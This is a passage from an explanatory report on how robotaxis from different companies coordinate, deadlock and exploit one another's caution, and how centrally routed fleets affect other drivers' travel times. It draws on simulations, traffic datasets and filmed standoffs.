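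p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

| chances of yielding | success | both yield | both drive on | average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9 and 0.9** | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 5.6 |
| **0.5 and 0.5** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| **0.9 and 0.1** | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.2 |

Two cautious cars, each of which yields nine times in ten, get past each other in only 18% of attempts. After ten attempts, they still have a 14% chance of being stuck. If a pushy car that yields one time in ten replaces one of them, the success rate rises to 82%. Identical cautious cars can therefore do worse than different ones. Two identical cars succeed in at most 50% of attempts, however often their developer makes them yield. If they always yield, they never get past each other and are in deadlock, a state in which each agent in a group waits for another, so none moves.

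The cautious pair does have less serious failures. Its cars drive at each other in 1% of attempts, compared with 9% for the mixed pair. When this happens, a car that has driven in too far may have to reverse.

Here the cross-play success rate is higher than the average of the two self-play rates by exactly (p − q)². In the passing-lane example, where p and q are the chances of pulling right, the cross-play rate is lower than the average by (p − q)². For cars that choose blindly, at least, mixing different makes of car helps when the cars have to do opposite things and hurts when they have to do the same thing.

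### Memory, delay and priority

Real cars can remember that the last attempt failed, but memory alone does not help two copies. If each does the opposite of what it just did, they both yield, then both drive on, then both yield again. Combining memory with chance works better. If the cautious cars switch to tossing a coin after a failed attempt, the average number of attempts falls from 5.6 to 2.6, although the cars drive at each other in a quarter of the later attempts.

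A gentler method is a random delay, in which each car waits for a random time of up to five seconds and then goes, unless it has already seen the other car move. If a car needs half a second to notice movement, the two start too close together in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of attempts. Doubling the longest delay to ten seconds cuts this to about 10% but raises the average wait before either car moves from 1.7 to 3.3 seconds. Makers would also have to agree on the longest delay, because a car that waits up to two seconds will go first in 90% of its meetings with a car that waits up to ten.

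A priority rule, such as "the nearer car goes first", does not rely on chance. However, both cars must identify the same car as nearer, which is hard when their distances are almost equal. Cars from different makers may also measure distance differently. The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that Tesla's taxis rely on cameras, while Waymo and Zoox add radar and lasers. Both makers must also adopt the same priority rule.

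### Leaving the choice open

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to two kinds of incompatibility. Cars with different software may select different solutions, so each plans for the other to pull in. Cars with identical software in symmetrical positions make the same move, which fails if one needs to pull in and the other to drive on. A car can't determine in advance whether the car it meets will have the same software.

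Their method is to keep every acceptable outcome open and choose between them during the meeting. Each car keeps a running number, which Qi and colleagues call its opinion. Say that a positive opinion means driving on and a negative one means giving way. Leaving out any built-in preference, the opinions z₁ and z₂ change at the rates

dz₁/dt = −d·z₁ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₁ − z₂))

dz₂/dt = −d·z₂ + ρ·tanh(κ(z₂ − z₁)).

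The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The constant d pulls each opinion back towards zero, while ρ and κ set how strongly a car reacts to the difference between the two.

Adding the equations makes the tanh terms cancel, so the sum of the opinions shrinks at rate d, and any leaning the cars share fades. Subtracting them shows that the difference, D = z₁ − z₂, changes at the rate (2ρκ − d)·D while it is small, so it grows whenever ρ is larger than d/(2κ). A tiny difference between the cars, perhaps from sensor noise, then pushes one opinion up and the other down until they level off with opposite signs. In the worked example, where all three constants equal 3, they settle near 1 and −1.

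A car cannot observe another car's opinion directly, so it has to estimate it from movement. In the narrow-street simulation, the software compares the other car's velocity with the velocity predicted for each option (going forward, back, left or right, or waiting) and picks the one that fits best.

Qi and colleagues simulated 100 meetings for every pairing of four strategies. A car using the first strategy always played its part in outcome A, where one particular car pulls in. A car using the second always played its part in outcome B, where the other car pulls in. The third strategy gave priority to the car nearer the narrow part. The table shows the percentage of successful meetings.

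| | fixed on A | fixed on B | priority rule | opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **fixed on A** | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| **fixed on B** | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| **priority rule** | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| **opinion-guided** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When both cars used the priority rule, it failed in 24% of meetings, when the cars were almost equally near and noise or delay made them disagree about who should go first. The fixed strategies score 100 when paired with themselves only because the simulation assigned each car its role, whereas on a real street nothing determines which taxi should pull in.

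The result in the bottom row is impressive, but it depends on favorable conditions. Each opinion-guided car had its own randomly drawn initial bias, so even the "identical" pairs differed slightly. Real cars would also differ slightly, which makes this less of a concern. The guarantee also requires both cars to work from the same list of acceptable outcomes and to be ready to take part in one of them, which rules out a car that has frozen because of a fault.

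A more serious limit is that the method handles only two agents choosing between two options. With three cars, the equations no longer guarantee that the opinions settle into compatible roles. Qi and colleagues also simulated a fleet of ten cars, all of which reached their destinations, but assumed that no car would meet more than one other at a time.

### Finding deadlocks in simulation

A developer checking whether its own cars get stuck has to tell a deadlock from an ordinary stop in a queue or at a red light. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a wait-for graph, a diagram with a dot for each car and an arrow from each waiting car to the car it is waiting for. A deadlock appears as a loop of arrows. If cars 1 and 2 wait for each other, neither will move. If car 3 waits behind them, its arrow leads into the loop but no arrow leads back to it, so it is stuck but not part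 of the cause.

The difficulty is drawing the arrows, because driving software doesn't report why a car has stopped. STCLocker, the testing program that Cheng and colleagues built, infers this from movement alone. It draws an arrow from car 1 to car 2 if two conditions hold:

- Car 1 has been practically stationary (below about 0.01 m/s) for five seconds.
- The path that car 1 seemed to be taking just before it stopped overlaps in both space and time with the predicted path of car 2.

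Deadlocks are rare, so STCLocker also searches for scenes likely to cause them. A scene specifies where and when each car starts and where it is going. The program runs each scene in the CARLA driving simulator and scores it on how often the cars' paths cross, how close together in time cars reach a crossing point, and how slowly they are moving when they reach it. It keeps the highest-scoring scenes and alters them. For example, if one car reaches a crossing point four seconds after another, the program can start the late car two seconds earlier and the early car two seconds later. It can also add a car whose route crosses the others'.

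Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems. Roach is a policy learned by trial and error. OpenCDA is built from separate modules, follows explicit rules and lets cars communicate. They searched for deadlocks at a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge, spending two hours on each. For comparison, they also tried random scenes and DoppelTest, an existing tool that looks for safety violations among several automated cars. The table gives the average number of deadlock scenes found over five repetitions, with the number that people confirmed from recordings in brackets.

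| search method | Roach | OpenCDA | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **random** | 7.6 (5.4) | 38.0 (21.8) | 45.6 (27.2) |
| **DoppelTest** | 6.2 (5.0) | 52.6 (29.2) | 58.8 (34.2) |
| **STCLocker** | 65.4 (46.4) | 122.8 (48.2) | 188.2 (94.6) |

STCLocker found 188.2 apparent deadlocks, 3.2 times as many as the best alternative's 58.8, but people confirmed only half of STCLocker's. Counting only confirmed deadlocks, its lead falls to 2.8 times. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA because it produced far fewer deadlocks, but the confirmed counts are almost equal, at 46.4 and 48.2. The random scenes are better evidence for a difference, because OpenCDA had four times as many confirmed deadlocks in them. OpenCDA's cars still deadlocked even though they could communicate.

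These numbers don't measure how often cars would get stuck in traffic, because STCLocker deliberately searches for deadlocks. The random scenes give a slightly better idea. At about 57 seconds per scene, the random search ran some 500 scenes per system, so roughly 1% of Roach's and 4% of OpenCDA's ended in a confirmed deadlock. But even these scenes put up to about six automated cars around one junction, and the simulator gave the cars perfect information about their surroundings.

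Cheng and colleagues ran the same system on every automated car in a test, so they did not test mixed groups. Their detector would work just as well on a mixed group, since it uses only the cars' movements. Someone could run each two-car scene four times, once with two Roach cars, once with two OpenCDA cars, and twice with one of each, swapping their positions. If the mixed pairs got stuck more often than the average of the two same-system pairs, the systems would be interfering with each other. In the blind-choice calculation, mixed pairs get stuck less often than that average, and it would be useful to know whether the same is true of real driving software.

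### What the filmed standoffs show

The October 2026 standoff in Austin happened on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. According to 快科技, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab also got involved. The person who filmed the scene said the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab tried to make way by reversing but went back and forth without clearing the jam. 快科技 blames separate algorithms that cannot negotiate right of way. That is plausible, but the article, which a user uploaded to a news site, contains no evidence from inside the cars and no quotes from the three companies. Herger mentions earlier "duels" between two robotaxis but doesn't give a cause.

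In the simple calculation, a car that backs off and a car that edges forward should get past each other easily, so something else must have stopped these two. The Zoox may have been in the way, or the Cybercab may have had nowhere to reverse to. The Cybercab may also have moved forward again each time before the Waymo could use the gap.

A standoff in Austin a week or so later seems to have started with an ordinary driving mistake. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) reports a passenger's account that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the passenger's Cybercab. The Cybercab could not back out because another Waymo had come up behind it. The standoff would not have happened if the first Waymo had turned into the correct lane, though better negotiation might have ended it sooner.

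The San Francisco case of December 2025, which involved three Waymos, is the only one of these with an available explanation from the company. Landymore's *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo* reports that Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle two of its cars made "minor contact" during multi-point turns to get out of a dead end. A man who appeared to be a Waymo employee got into the car that stood across the street and backed it up. The other car then drove off by itself but soon stopped again. The third car arrived after the collision and waited for the road to clear, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*.

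So this may not have been a deadlock in the strict sense. If each car stopped because of the contact, neither was waiting for the other to go first, and a more decisive right-of-way rule would not have freed them. The third car was just in a queue. Qi and colleagues argue that identical software prevents cars from one company from taking different roles, and they cite other videos of stuck robotaxis as examples. Their reasoning is sound for cars in symmetrical positions, but these two were not, since one lay across the street and the other was driving up it.

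Videos are poor evidence of why cars stopped, because filming usually starts afterward. They don't show what each car had detected, what it was waiting for, or whether a remote worker had told it to stay put. Cars stopped together also aren't necessarily waiting for each other. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman stuck for 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a traffic light, but nothing in the story suggests that the two cars were waiting for each other.

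These clips are even worse evidence about frequency, since hardly anyone films two robotaxis passing without trouble. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026) describes one exception, a February 2026 clip of a Tesla robotaxi in Austin swerving around an oncoming Waymo without a standoff. It got attention because it looked like a near miss. Waymo reports its serious crashes against the 271 million miles its cars have driven, according to Alvarez. To calculate a rate of standoffs, someone would similarly have to count the times robotaxis meet on narrow streets, including the uneventful ones, and no company appears to publish that count.

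### Reading another car's movements

Human drivers settle many of these meetings with a nod or a wave, as 快科技 points out. Driverless cars have to rely on position, speed and timing. Edging forward signals that a car intends to go first. Pulling in beside the kerb is a fairly reliable signal that it is giving way, because it would have to pull out again before it could go first. Stopping in the lane is much harder to interpret, since the car may be giving way or its software may not have decided yet.

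One vehicle's hesitation can also make another hesitate. In one of the deadlocks that Cheng and colleagues describe, an OpenCDA car on a motorway slowed to join a platoon led by another car, and the leader slowed to avoid the joining car. Each had a sensible reason to slow, but both ended up stopping. A human driver in the lead car might have sped up to make their intention clear.

Whether two driving policies can interpret each other's signals depends partly on how they were trained. Policies trained on recordings of human drivers have a common reference, so they should interpret a slow approach to a junction in roughly the same way. But the recordings show how the cars moved and usually leave out the drivers' nods and waves. They also contain few, if any, meetings between two driverless cars. Two such policies might therefore interpret each other's signals well in ordinary traffic but poorly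 when each car is waiting for the other to go.

In self-play, a policy trains only with copies of itself. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) warns that this often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together. In a driving simulator, the copies might learn to use a slight swerve to the left to mean "you go", a signal that other cars on the road would not have learned.

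Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, offer some evidence of what happens when self-play policies meet other traffic. They trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, with 32 simulated road users at a time in an area 200 metres square. To vary the traffic, they gave the drivers different priorities. Some put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely disregarded collisions. All the drivers in a training run still used the same neural network.

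The researchers then tested the policies in CARLA, among vehicles controlled by the simulator's own software. Cars driven by the policies became blocked in 17% of scenarios. In some of these, the car failed to complete a tight turn. In the others, it pulled out to pass the vehicle ahead with another vehicle coming towards it. Both braked in time to avoid a collision, but then neither made way for the other. In training, the oncoming vehicle would have been driven by a copy of the policy that had learned to resolve such standoffs, which may be why the policy could not handle a vehicle that simply stopped.

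Self-play doesn't always lead to this. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system that Sisask and colleagues were trying to reproduce, rarely got blocked on the same routes. Its network was about ten times as large, and it had trained on CARLA's own maps, so unfamiliar roads may explain part of the difference.

The same policies had received no reward for stopping at stop signs, and they generally stopped only if another vehicle was approaching. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them the car had nobody it needed to interact with, and in another 24% it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policies had learned fairly well to give way when necessary, but they had not learned to make a full stop at the line. A driver who expects that stop could easily assume that a car rolling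 past the line won't give way.

More direct tests pair policies that were trained separately. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained policies with a method called NOMAD, using different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices made during training), and then had them drive together. It also tested a policy among vehicles that replayed the recorded movements of human drivers. NOMAD kept its advantages in both tests, so they did not depend on conventions specific to one training run.

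This is encouraging, but policies that differ only in their random seeds share a training method, a set of rewards and a simulator, while a Waymo and a Zoox may share none of these. The replayed human drivers cannot react. A recorded driver keeps going even if the policy has clearly claimed the gap, so the test measures whether the policy can cope with people's movements, but not whether people could understand the policy's movements.

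Nobody appears to have published a test that pairs the driving software of two robotaxi companies. Research on zero-shot coordination suggests that developers could agree on how to train their software without revealing it. In the approach that *Expected Return Symmetries* describes, developers agree on a learning rule, train their agents separately with no further contact, and only then bring them together for cross-play. For robotaxis, this could mean agreeing to train against a wide range of partners, including cars that stop and wait. A joint trial would have to record which car gave way in each meeting as well as whether both got through, because one company's cars could get a perfect score on the second measure by giving way every time.

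## Testing whether cautious vehicles are exploited

A car that always gives way rarely causes a standoff, but other road users may learn to push in front of it. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car at a crossing play a similar game, as do two cars that want the same gap.

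Suppose that either side loses 5 seconds by waiting, and that a collision is as bad as losing 500,000 seconds, or about six days. These figures are invented. The table shows the seconds the pedestrian loses, then the seconds the car loses.

| | car yields | car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **pedestrian yields** | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **pedestrian goes** | 0, 5 | 500,000, 500,000 |

If the car is certain to yield, the pedestrian does better to go, because waiting loses 5 seconds and going loses nothing. If the car is certain to go, the pedestrian does better to wait. A human driver may be drunk, distracted or in a hurry, so the pedestrian can't be certain of either. If the driver fails to yield with probability q, a pedestrian who goes loses 500,000q seconds on average, so going is better than waiting only if q is below 1 in 100,000. Pedestrians are therefore better off waiting for human drivers if one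 in 1,000 fails to yield, but better off walking out in front of automated cars if only one in a million does.

To exploit an automated car's caution, a pedestrian has to recognise the car as automated before stepping out. *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* (Yvkoff, 2016) reports that Millard-Ball acknowledges this. People may well hesitate while they can't tell automated cars from human-driven ones. The developer must also want to avoid a collision even when the pedestrian is in the wrong, and liability is one reason to want this. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* (Maclean's) reports that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their automated cars.

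The car also has to be able to stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs almost 17 metres to stop, so even with very cautious software it will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead.

Real people may not reason like the pedestrian in the table. Kalantari (2023) found that drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals did not behave as they would in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. The argument therefore needs testing on people.

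### People against a car that always backs off

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test, run as an online game. Each participant drove towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other end. The car that started closer to the bridge had right of way. A round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds it took.

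For 18 participants, the self-driving car backed off whenever the person drove onto the bridge out of turn. Sixteen of them drove out of turn, and all sixteen did it again. For another 37, the car retaliated in the next round by taking the bridge first and blocking it for 18 seconds while sounding its horn, which left the person with about 2 cents. Of the 31 people in this group who drove out of turn, 14 never did so again.

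This is good evidence that many people will exploit a car that always backs off, at least when they are paid to hurry and risk nothing. Real drivers risk a crash if they misjudge the other car. The participants also met the same car 20 times in a row, which gave them time to learn how it behaved and a reason to fear retaliation. Drivers in a city may never knowingly meet the same robotaxi twice, although its whole fleet may behave the same way.

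People may also feel freer to take advantage of machines than of one another. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus and colleagues (2021) had people play one-off economic games with a human or an AI partner. Participants expected humans and AIs to cooperate about equally often, but they cooperated less with the AI. In a 2025 follow-up, Karpus and colleagues found this difference among American participants but not Japanese ones. People might therefore exploit robotaxis less in Tokyo than in Austin.

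### Cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for exploitation in real traffic. They used recordings Waymo released for research, each covering about nine seconds of driving by a Waymo and the vehicles around it. In 25,906 recordings, their software found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 of one cutting in ahead of another human-driven vehicle. It measured the gap between bumpers as the car crossed into the lane.

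| | ahead of the Waymo | ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| **median gap** | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| **gap under 5 m** | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| **gap from 5 to 10 m** | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| **gap of 10 m or more** | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| **median speed of the car cutting in** | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| **median speed advantage over the car behind** | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The two-metre difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is modest. If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap ahead of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time. Differences in speed don't fully explain this. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the car behind was going 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was still shorter ahead of the Waymo, at 7.51 metres compared with 9.25.

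They suggest that some drivers deliberately take gaps ahead of a Waymo that they would not take ahead of an attentive human. Drivers who counted on the Waymo to brake should be especially willing to take gaps of less than 5 metres, but those gaps were less common ahead of it. Most of the gaps ahead of the Waymo were between 5 and 10 metres, which might partly reflect the spacing it keeps. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this spacing from drivers' intentions.

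They also treat the larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, because drivers seem to approach the Waymo fast and expect it to make room. But the car that cuts in ends up in front, so if it is faster, the gap grows, which makes a short gap much less dangerous than if it were shrinking. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, the other car was at least as fast. (One passage in the paper reverses this, contradicting the paper's own definitions.) At the median speeds, the shorter gap ahead of the Waymo would become as long as the other gap after about 2.3 seconds.

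A cut-in can still turn dangerous if the driver brakes after moving over. In an example that Alhuraish and colleagues describe in detail, the gap shrank from 12 metres to 5. But the Waymo was already closing in on the other car when that car crossed the line, which was true in fewer than 9% of the cases.

Alhuraish and colleagues also offer the more innocent explanation that drivers correctly see less risk in moving ahead of a car that brakes smoothly and reliably. The recordings can't show which explanation is right because they capture the cars' movements but not the drivers' motives. Whatever the motive, cut-ins had little effect on the Waymo's passengers. The Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

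Some of the measurements need checking. The paper defines the minimum distance as the smallest separation between bumpers during the lane change, so it can't be larger than the gap at entry. Yet its medians are 12.1 metres ahead of the Waymo and 13.2 metres ahead of human drivers. Perhaps the software measured between the cars' centres, which would add roughly the length of a car. The median lane change also lasted only 0.6 seconds, just above the software's 0.5-second minimum. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, timed whole lane changes in the same collection of recordings and found averages of 3.6 seconds for the brisker ones and 4.6 seconds for the gentler.

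Some of the 706 drivers may have cut in ahead of a Waymo that a human was driving. Waymo calls its open data an "unlabeled mixture" of manual and autonomous driving and warns against using it to evaluate how any vehicle really performs. *PAVE* (2025), a paper on another driving dataset, confirms that Waymo's motion recordings don't identify which segments were manual and which were autonomous.

The recordings are also old and selective. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) explain that Waymo picked scenes with interesting interactions, such as lane changes and close encounters. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the recordings, which predate 2021, with 2023 helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix. They found that Waymo's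 recordings underrepresented sudden braking and short gaps between vehicles.

Chung and colleagues' own results show little sign of people cutting in aggressively ahead of Waymos. They sorted 7,636 lane changes into gentler and more aggressive ones, using features such as duration and sideways speed. Of the lane changes human drivers made, 61% were gentler ahead of a Waymo, compared with 57% ahead of a human-driven vehicle. Gap size was not one of the features, so both findings could be right if people were moving gently into shorter gaps.

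A more direct sign of exploitation would be drivers choosing to cut in ahead of a Waymo more often than ahead of the cars around it. Alhuraish and colleagues found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human-driven vehicles, but that total covers every human-driven vehicle within 75 metres of the Waymo. They don't report how many there were in a typical recording. If there were more than four or five, the Waymo had more cut-ins than the average human-driven vehicle near it. A fair comparison would also have to allow for the longer gap the Waymo leaves in front of it, since longer gaps attract cut-ins whoever is driving, as they do with smoothing cars.

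### What drivers know about the other car

Experiments, unlike traffic recordings, can control what drivers know about a car. Chung and colleagues describe a field test by Soni and colleagues in which 18 drivers accepted shorter gaps with an automated vehicle than with a human-driven one. Trende and colleagues got a similar result. But *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) points out that both teams had told participants beforehand how the automated vehicle would behave, and cites several studies that gave no such information and found no difference.

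Their own study is one of the more careful ones. Thirty people in a driving simulator decided whether to overtake a slow car while another car came towards them. In half of the trials, a researcher sat at a second, unconnected steering wheel and pretended to drive the oncoming car. The same software drove it every time, so only the participants' beliefs differed. Across more than 3,400 decisions, those beliefs had no detectable effect. Given the reported margin of error, believing the oncoming car was automated could have raised the odds of overtaking by about 12% at most.

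Drivers have a strong reason not to exploit cautious vehicles when overtaking, because misjudging the oncoming car could cause a head-on crash. They might take more liberties when changing lanes in slow traffic. Still, the studies together suggest that people's beliefs about automated cars affect their driving more than small differences they notice on the road. According to Chung and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that people followed an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated.

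If this is right, exploitation could become more common as people learn how robotaxis behave by riding in them or watching others push in front of them. Waymo's recordings from before 2021 would then understate how often it happens now. Nobody appears to have tested this by following drivers in one city over several years.

### Whether one company's cars exploit another's

Millard-Ball warns that automated cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could predict that the other would brake. According to Yvkoff, one of Millard-Ball's scenarios is that "a Honda might cut off a Toyota, but not another Honda".

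A developer could deliberately program its vehicles to exploit cautious ones. Robotaxis are easy to recognise, so the software could identify a cautious make and push in front of it. This would be risky for the developer, because a regulator or a court might find the instruction in its code.

Learning could produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it. Cooper and colleagues calculated that, against a person who always made the best reply, their self-driving car would earn the most by taking the bridge first every time, even when the person had right of way. A program that learns by trial and error and is scored only on its own passengers' time would tend to find the same strategy if the cars it trained with always backed off.

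Pushing in can also be a side effect of ordinary settings. Suppose one developer's cars keep a time gap of 1 second and will move into any gap longer than 1.5 seconds, while another developer's cars keep a gap of 2 seconds and will only move into gaps longer than 2.5 seconds. The first developer's cars can always cut in ahead of the second's, but the second's can never cut in ahead of the first's, even though neither developer has programmed its cars to treat the other's differently.

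There is no good public evidence that robotaxis from different companies exploit each other's caution. None of the 7,636 lane changes that Chung and colleagues studied involved two automated vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues saw no such lane change in Phoenix. In the October standoff in Austin, the Waymo reportedly edged forward while the Cybercab reversed, but a single video can't show whether the Waymo was relying on the Cybercab to give way.

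A swap test could provide better evidence. Testers would run the same set of meetings twice, on a track or in simulation, with the suspect car facing a cautious car the first time and an assertive one the second. The suspect should have right of way in half of the meetings. For each car, the testers would record how much time it loses compared with driving the same route alone. The results might look like this:

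| the suspect car meets | suspect loses | other car loses | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a cautious car** | 1 second | 9 seconds | 10 seconds |
| **an assertive car** | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |

In this invented example, the suspect car gains 4 seconds per meeting from the other car's caution. The total delay hardly changes, so the caution mainly moves delay from the suspect car to the cautious one. If the total had risen to 30 seconds with the assertive car, the caution would have been preventing standoffs, and removing it would be a mistake. If time losses typically vary by about 5 seconds from one meeting to the next, testers would need roughly 100 meetings with each partner to detect a 2-second difference reliably.

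The testers should also record how often the suspect tries to go first when it doesn't have right of way. If it does this equally often with both partners, fixed settings are the likely cause. If it does this more often with the cautious car, it is adapting to that car's behaviour. To check whether it is also responding to the make, testers could run the same cautious software in simulated cars of two makes. If the suspect pushes in front of only one of them, it is responding to the make, though testers would need the developer's records to tell whether anyone intended this.

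### Assertive driving, unmarked cars and fines

The obvious remedy is to make cautious cars more assertive. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) proposes a system that defends the car's right of way against "road bullying", meaning cut-ins that leave less than 1.5 seconds before a collision. It cites research showing that up to 20.6% of cut-ins in Shanghai are this close, and that existing cruise control disengages in around 40% of such cases.

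A car can discourage cut-ins by keeping a shorter gap, but this makes its cruise control more likely to amplify disturbances and leaves less room if someone cuts in anyway. Alhuraish and colleagues instead recommend adding a buffer of at least 2 metres, which would make each cut-in safer but probably lead to more of them.

Assertiveness at a crossing is harder to justify. In the payoff example, pedestrians would stop walking out if the car refused to yield slightly more often than once in 100,000 meetings, but only a car that would actually hit somebody could do this. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result with a more detailed model in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* If a vehicle can signal its intentions only through its position, the best strategies for both sides include some chance of a collision. They suggest adding other signals to reduce that chance. Retaliating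 with delay, as Cooper and colleagues' car did, avoids the collision, but blocking a real street for 18 seconds would also delay everyone waiting behind.

Some evidence suggests that people give way more to a car that plans around their reactions. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) tested software that predicts how a human driver will respond to each manoeuvre it could make, then chooses one accordingly. Twenty people in a virtual-reality simulator merged with this car and with one another, without knowing that software drove some of the cars. When joining from a slip road, they merged ahead of the software less often than ahead of a human. They also collided with the software's car in about 3% of trials, against 1% with human drivers. The difference in collisions was not statistically significant, but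 it is a reason to test assertive software carefully before it goes on the road.

Leaving automated cars unmarked might work well to stop people from exploiting them. With the figures in the payoff example, a pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart should keep waiting until about 99% of them are automated, because even a few human drivers make walking out too dangerous. Yvkoff reports that Volvo planned to leave the automated cars in its pilot programme unmarked. Robotaxis with conspicuous sensors or, like the Cybercab, no steering wheel would be difficult to disguise. Another company's software could also recognise a cautious car by how it drives, so leaving the car unmarked would do little to protect it. Emergency crews also have good reasons to want to know which cars are driverless.

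Enforcement looks more promising where the rules are clear. If drivers value their time at $20 an hour, the 5 seconds they save by pushing in are worth about 3 cents. A $100 fine would outweigh that if more than one offender in 3,600 had to pay it. Robotaxis already record their surroundings, so finding offenders would be cheap, though many people would dislike having taxis report them to the police. Fines also can't stop drivers from taking short but legal gaps.

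According to Yvkoff, legislators could crack down on jaywalking or excuse automated cars from responsibility when someone else breaks the rules. The second option would weaken a developer's reason to protect careless pedestrians, and faster taxis do not seem to justify that. Millard-Ball points out that cities could instead welcome the change and give pedestrians more of the street.

Rules would be easier to enforce against developers than against millions of drivers. If a swap test showed that one company's cars repeatedly took other cars' right of way, a regulator could order a software change, and one update would reach the whole fleet.

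## Judging what a centrally routed fleet does to other drivers

A company that routes its whole fleet centrally partly controls how crowded each road gets, so it can slow other drivers down even if none of its cars takes a gap or a right of way from them. Whether other drivers end up worse off depends on what the company is trying to achieve, how large its fleet is and how those drivers respond.

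### A hundred cars and two routes

The usual baseline is user equilibrium, the state in which no driver could arrive sooner by changing route while everyone else keeps to theirs. Suppose two routes lead from a suburb to a city centre, with travel times in minutes of

time on A = 10 + 0.2 × (vehicles on A)

time on B = 20 + 0.1 × (vehicles on B).

If 100 drivers choose for themselves, about 67 take route A and 33 take route B, and both routes take 23.3 minutes. An even split would lower the average to 22.5 minutes, with A taking 20 minutes and B taking 25. But independent drivers would not keep to this split, because anyone on B could save almost five minutes by moving to A. An operator can tell some of its cars to stay on B.

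Now let one operator control 40 of the cars, while the 60 human drivers stay split 40 on A and 20 on B. If the operator sends f of its cars along A, then A takes 18 + 0.2f minutes and B takes 26 − 0.1f. Adding up the minutes for each group gives

T_fleet = 0.3f² − 12f + 1,040

T_human = 6f + 1,240.

Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, write the operator's goal as a weighted sum of the two totals, which it tries to make as small as possible:

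λ_fleet · T_fleet + λ_human · T_human.

A positive weight means the operator wants that group's trips to be short, and a negative weight means it wants them long. In the example, if λ_fleet is positive, the best choice is f = 20 − 10·λ_human/λ_fleet, or the nearest value between 0 and 40. The table gives average times in minutes. In the last column, the humans have adapted and the operator has kept its split.

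| fleet | λ_fleet, λ_human | fleet cars on A | fleet | humans | humans after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **selfish** | 1, 0 | 20 | 23.0 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| **social** | 1, 1 | 10 | 23.8 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| **altruistic** | 0, 1 | 0 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| **competitive** | 1, −1 | 30 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| **malicious** | 0, −1 | 40 | 26.0 | 24.7 | 23.3 |

At first the selfish fleet helps the humans more than it helps itself, because it keeps some of its cars off A, the route most humans take. But A now takes 22 minutes and B takes 24, so humans on B move to A until both routes take 23.3 minutes again. Even if the operator readjusts each time the humans do, everyone ends up at 23.3. The humans undo the malicious fleet's harm in the same way, by moving to B.

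The altruistic fleet is the exception because there are too few humans to equalize the two routes' times. Even with all 60 humans on A, that route takes only 22 minutes, while the fleet takes 24 on B.

Jamróz and Kucharski likewise find that when two routes are identical, human drivers offset any fixed split of the fleet between the two. So a fleet can do lasting harm only if the human drivers fail to even out the travel times or the operator keeps changing its routing.

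### Why a selfish fleet can slow people down

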